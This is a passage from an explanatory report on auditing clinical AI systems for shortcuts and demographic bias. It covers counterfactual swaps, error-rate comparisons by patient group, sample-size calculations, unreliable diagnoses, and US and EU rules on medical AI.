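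To spot a shortcut, people need useful evidence as well as a warning. In Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers, people who had been warned about shortcuts rejected the flawed model only when they also saw the results of a concept test.

A system can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and real cases of respiratory failure. For conditions the model tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than when they worked without AI. The researchers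 used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a hospital would need another way to identify predictions affected by a shortcut.

Side-by-side counterfactuals most directly address the problem of judging a model from a single case. Suppose a model gives an 85-year-old a pneumonia score of 80, but gives the same record a score of 30 when the age is changed to 45. A doctor could then ask whether age alone justifies the difference, without having to interpret highlighted bones.

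Some evidence suggests that people find such comparisons helpful. The review of imaging explanations describes an experiment with 118 people, in which counterfactual images from GANterfactual, the method of Mertes and colleagues, led to better understanding and more trust than two attribution methods did. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is harmful if the model is flawed. For text, Adiba and Beheshti (2025), in *Tell Me You're Biased Without Telling Me You're Biased!*, vary the age, gender and location in a clinical question, and use both language models and people to judge the answers for bias. They designed this to test models before clinical use, so it doesn't show whether doctors would make better decisions if they saw the comparison.

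Because models' answers also vary at random, a comparison could mislead a doctor unless it combined several runs of each version.

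## Which audits would find a shortcut in a system in clinical use?

Researchers found the best-known racial bias in a working medical algorithm without any explanation from the algorithm. US health systems used this commercial algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared its risk scores with health records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%.

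The developers had trained the program to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for illness. US health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because of unequal access to care, so Black patients got lower scores even though the program did not receive the patient's race. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so an audit that compared the scores with spending would have found little wrong. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to retrain the program on a mix of cost and health measures, the disparity shrank by 84%.

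A faithful rationale would probably not have revealed the problem either. It would have cited past spending and diagnoses, because these produced the score, and a reader would have recognized the problem only by already knowing that spending understates illness in Black patients. Strictly speaking, this was a badly chosen label rather than a shortcut, but patients lose care in both cases, and an audit of a system in clinical use should be able to find both.

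### What each audit can find

Auditors can compare error rates between patient groups, change the demographic details in a patient's record and rerun the model, test the model at an outside hospital, or examine its internal representations. These audits have different requirements and can miss different shortcuts.

| Audit | Access to the model | Data | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates by group | Outputs only | Patients' groups and reliable diagnoses | The cause of a gap; shortcuts that leave error rates equal |
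| Counterfactual swap | Ability to run edited cases | Realistic cases, with or without diagnoses | Proxies that the edit leaves in place |
| Outside hospital | Ability to run the model there | Diagnoses from a hospital with different patterns | Shortcuts that hold at both hospitals |
| Internal representations | Weights or internal activity | Patients' groups | Whether the model uses what it encodes |

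Comparing error rates by race would have exposed the bias in the cost-prediction program if the auditors had used illness as the outcome. A counterfactual swap of the patient's race would have changed nothing, because race was not an input. Testing the program at an outside hospital would have helped little, since the gap in spending exists across the country. A probe might have recovered race from the patients' billing data, but that would not have shown that the label was at fault.

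In other systems, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 when it triages emergency patients, changing a patient's stated demographics reveals what a comparison of groups misses. But even when the case is written text, an auditor who replaces "Black" with "white" may leave in proxies for race, such as an address, an insurer or a nurse's choice of words.

Testing at an outside hospital is the standard way to find a site shortcut, as with the pneumonia model that had learned to recognise its training hospitals. But a model that relies on staff X-raying the sickest patients in bed will do equally well at any hospital with the same practice. Auditors should therefore look for a hospital where the suspected pattern is weaker or reversed. Even then, the test may miss a shortcut based on the patient's sex.

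Hospitals can seldom check a model's internal representations because vendors of commercial systems rarely give them the weights. Developers can run this check, and it is most useful after another audit has found a gap, when they need to know whether removing demographic information would reduce that gap.

### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose that a model misses 30% of sick patients in one group and 20% in another, and auditors want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. In the formula below, 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power:

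sick patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 − 0.20)² = 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

The 290 includes only patients with the disease, so if 5% of patients have it, the auditors need about 5,800 patients from each group. For a smaller gap, such as 25% against 20%, the formula gives about 1,090 sick patients per group, so the auditors would need about 21,800 patients from each.

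Few hospitals have groups of equal size. If the group with the higher miss rate makes up 10% of patients, the larger comparison group slightly reduces the number of sick patients needed from the smaller group, to about 180. Finding them still takes about 36,000 patients overall. A single hospital could reach that total when checking Black patients for a common disease, but would be unlikely to have enough data for Black women over 80 and a rare one. Hospitals that use the same version of the model can pool their results, though a pooled average may hide a gap that exists at only one of them.

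When an audit includes too few patients, finding no significant gap between groups is weak evidence that the gap is small. Auditors should report the range of gaps compatible with their data. For example, with 50 sick patients in each group and miss rates of 30% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −7 to 27 percentage points.

### Missing records and unreliable diagnoses

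To compare groups, auditors need to know who belongs to each, but many records omit a patient's race or contain a clerk's guess. Some auditors estimate race from names and addresses instead. Putting patients in the wrong group usually makes a gap look smaller. If 15% of the sick patients in each of two equally sized groups are assigned to the other group, miss rates of 30% and 20% will appear as 28.5% and 21.5%. The apparent gap falls from 10 points to 7, and auditors need about twice as many patients to detect it.

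Missing records can also bias the result in either direction. For example, staff may not ask about race when a patient arrives unconscious, so an audit of complete records would leave out some of the most urgent cases. Auditors can at least check whether the model's scores differ between patients with and without a recorded race. Counterfactual swaps avoid this problem because the auditors write the demographic details themselves.

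Unreliable diagnoses are more dangerous, because they can reverse an audit's result. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick patients, and the model misses 30 in group A and 20 in group B. Doctors later find only six of the 30 in A, but 10 of the 20 in B. The records then show 76 sick patients in A, of whom the model missed 8%, and 90 in B, of whom it missed 11%. An auditor relying on these records would conclude that the model serves group A better.

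Data from more patients would not correct this error, so auditors need an outcome that depends less on the same doctors' decisions, such as a laboratory value or a later emergency admission. Obermeyer's team used signs of uncontrolled illness. For scans, experts can reread a random sample of the images that the model labeled normal, without seeing the model's output or the patient's race.

### Changes after approval

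An audit covers one version of a model and one patient population, and either may change. A hospital may buy new scanners or begin to serve a different neighbourhood. Using the model can also change its labels, because doctors who trust it may not order a test that would have revealed a disease it missed.

Developers also update their models. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI devices whose makers want to plan changes in advance. Once the agency authorises such a plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The original application's results by patient group may then describe a version that no hospital still uses.

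The sample sizes make this worse. At a hospital that runs a model on 20,000 patients a year, a group that makes up 10% of them will include about 100 patients a year with a disease of 5% prevalence. Collecting the 180 patients in the earlier example would take almost two years, and the developer might release several updates in that time. A counterfactual swap doesn't require outcome data, so auditors can repeat it on the same cases before each update goes into use.

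### What the rules require

None of the main US federal or EU rules on medical AI expressly requires a hospital to measure a model's error rates by race or sex. Most of their requirements about patient groups apply to developers.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Results by patient group | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 1557, decision support tools | In force | Not specified | Not specified |
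| US transparency rule for health-record software | Repeal takes effect within weeks | Measures of fairness | Of the tool, not of each prediction |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, not binding | Recommended | Of the device, not a rationale for each prediction |
| EU AI Act, medical devices | Main duties start on 2 August 2028 | Where appropriate | Information that helps users interpret the output |

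Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Its regulations, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, apply the ban to tools that support clinical decisions. Hospitals and other covered organisations must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in a letter that the regulations do not prescribe which steps to take. They also set no schedule for checking a tool, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

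The wording about inputs more clearly covers a formula with an explicit term for race than an X-ray classifier that can infer race from pixels. A hospital could argue that it has no duty to identify such a classifier, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

These duties remain in force, although a court struck down other parts of the same regulations. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms this and lists the void provisions, all of which concern gender identity. It is uncertain how strictly HHS will enforce the remaining duties. Around the time they took effect in May 2025, the American College of Radiology noted that a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions less clear.

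A related change in July 2026 reduced the legal weight of unequal results. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and HHS regulations had extended the ban to practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. HHS ended liability based on effect alone, but it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is uncertain whether an unintended racial gap would still violate Section 1557.

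The federal transparency rule came closest to requiring the results an auditor needs. National Law Review reports that more than 96% of US hospitals use federally certified health-record software. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that since January 2025, developers of that software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's training data, known risks, validation and performance, and the regulations also list measures of fairness. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

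A new rule, HTI-5, removes both duties. The federal office that runs the certification programme had proposed to eliminate 34 of its 60 criteria, according to Covington (2026). The final rule eliminates 14, but still abolishes the list of facts, often called a model card. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027. Hospitals that want the facts after that will have to ask for them in their contracts.

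FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025, recommending that developers report performance for relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age and race. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* interprets the draft to mean that FDA also expects developers to address bias early and monitor devices for declining performance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include finalising this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI, the technology behind most written rationales. FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which asks for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

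US law gives developers of text-based clinical tools a reason to supply rationales. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. However, a rationale may omit the patient's race or sex even when either one changed the recommendation.

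The EU's AI Act is more explicit about patient groups. It treats AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale. Developers of these devices must examine the training data for possible biases and give users information that helps them interpret the output. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how the system performs for specific groups. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but this right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

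These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Mondaq gives 2 August 2028 as the date for medical devices. The duties could still change, because the amendment lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where device law offers equivalent protection, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. Taylor Wessing describes a separate Commission proposal that would make device law the main framework. The amendment already helps auditors by widening the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters because European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity.

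### How often developers and hospitals report results by group

Public documents on cleared devices seldom contain results by demographic group. Wu and colleagues, in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), examined FDA's summaries for 130 AI devices and found that only 17 reported considering performance in demographic subgroups. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the summaries for 692 devices. Only 3.6% gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the test data, and more than 80% did not give their ages. Developers may have sent FDA more than the summaries contain, so these figures show what a hospital can read before it buys a device and may understate how much testing took place.

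Many hospitals do check their models. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had tested them for bias. In the federal report on the 2024 survey, the share that evaluated models for bias was about three-quarters. Both figures are self-reported, and an evaluation for bias could range from a full comparison of error rates to a review of the vendor's marketing material. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test models locally, so patients at poorer hospitals have less protection.

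### A practical order of work

A hospital with limited data can start with the audits that need no outcomes and move on to slower ones as patients accumulate.

1. Before buying the model, ask what label the developers trained it to predict, and whether that label means the same thing in every patient group. This question alone might have exposed the cost-prediction program.
2. Decide with clinicians which uses of sex, age and ancestry are sound for this task.
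3. If the model reads text, run counterfactual swaps on a few thousand local cases and measure the noise floor. For images, ask the developer for results from hospitals with different equipment and patients.
4. Run the model on current patients without showing doctors its answers. Compare error rates by group against an outcome that does not depend on the model or on the doctors' usual diagnoses, and report the uncertainty.
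5. If a gap or an unexplained flip appears, look for the feature responsible. Rationales, attribution maps and internal checks can all suggest candidates.
6. Change the suspected feature and run the model again. Repeat the swaps before every update, and the comparison of error rates as often as the number of patients allows.

Rationales belong in the fifth step because auditors can read hundreds of them together, unlike a doctor with one patient. Suppose a triage model gives 100 women a less urgent level than otherwise identical men. If 40 of the women's rationales mention anxiety and only 10 of the men's do, the model may be attributing the same symptoms to anxiety more often in women. The auditors can test this by adding a sentence that rules out anxiety to the male and female versions of each case. If the difference in urgency shrinks by more than the noise floor, they have found part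 of the cause. If it does not, the mentions of anxiety were probably incidental, and the auditors should test another feature. Even if the rationales never mention sex, the auditors should still run the swaps and compare error rates.
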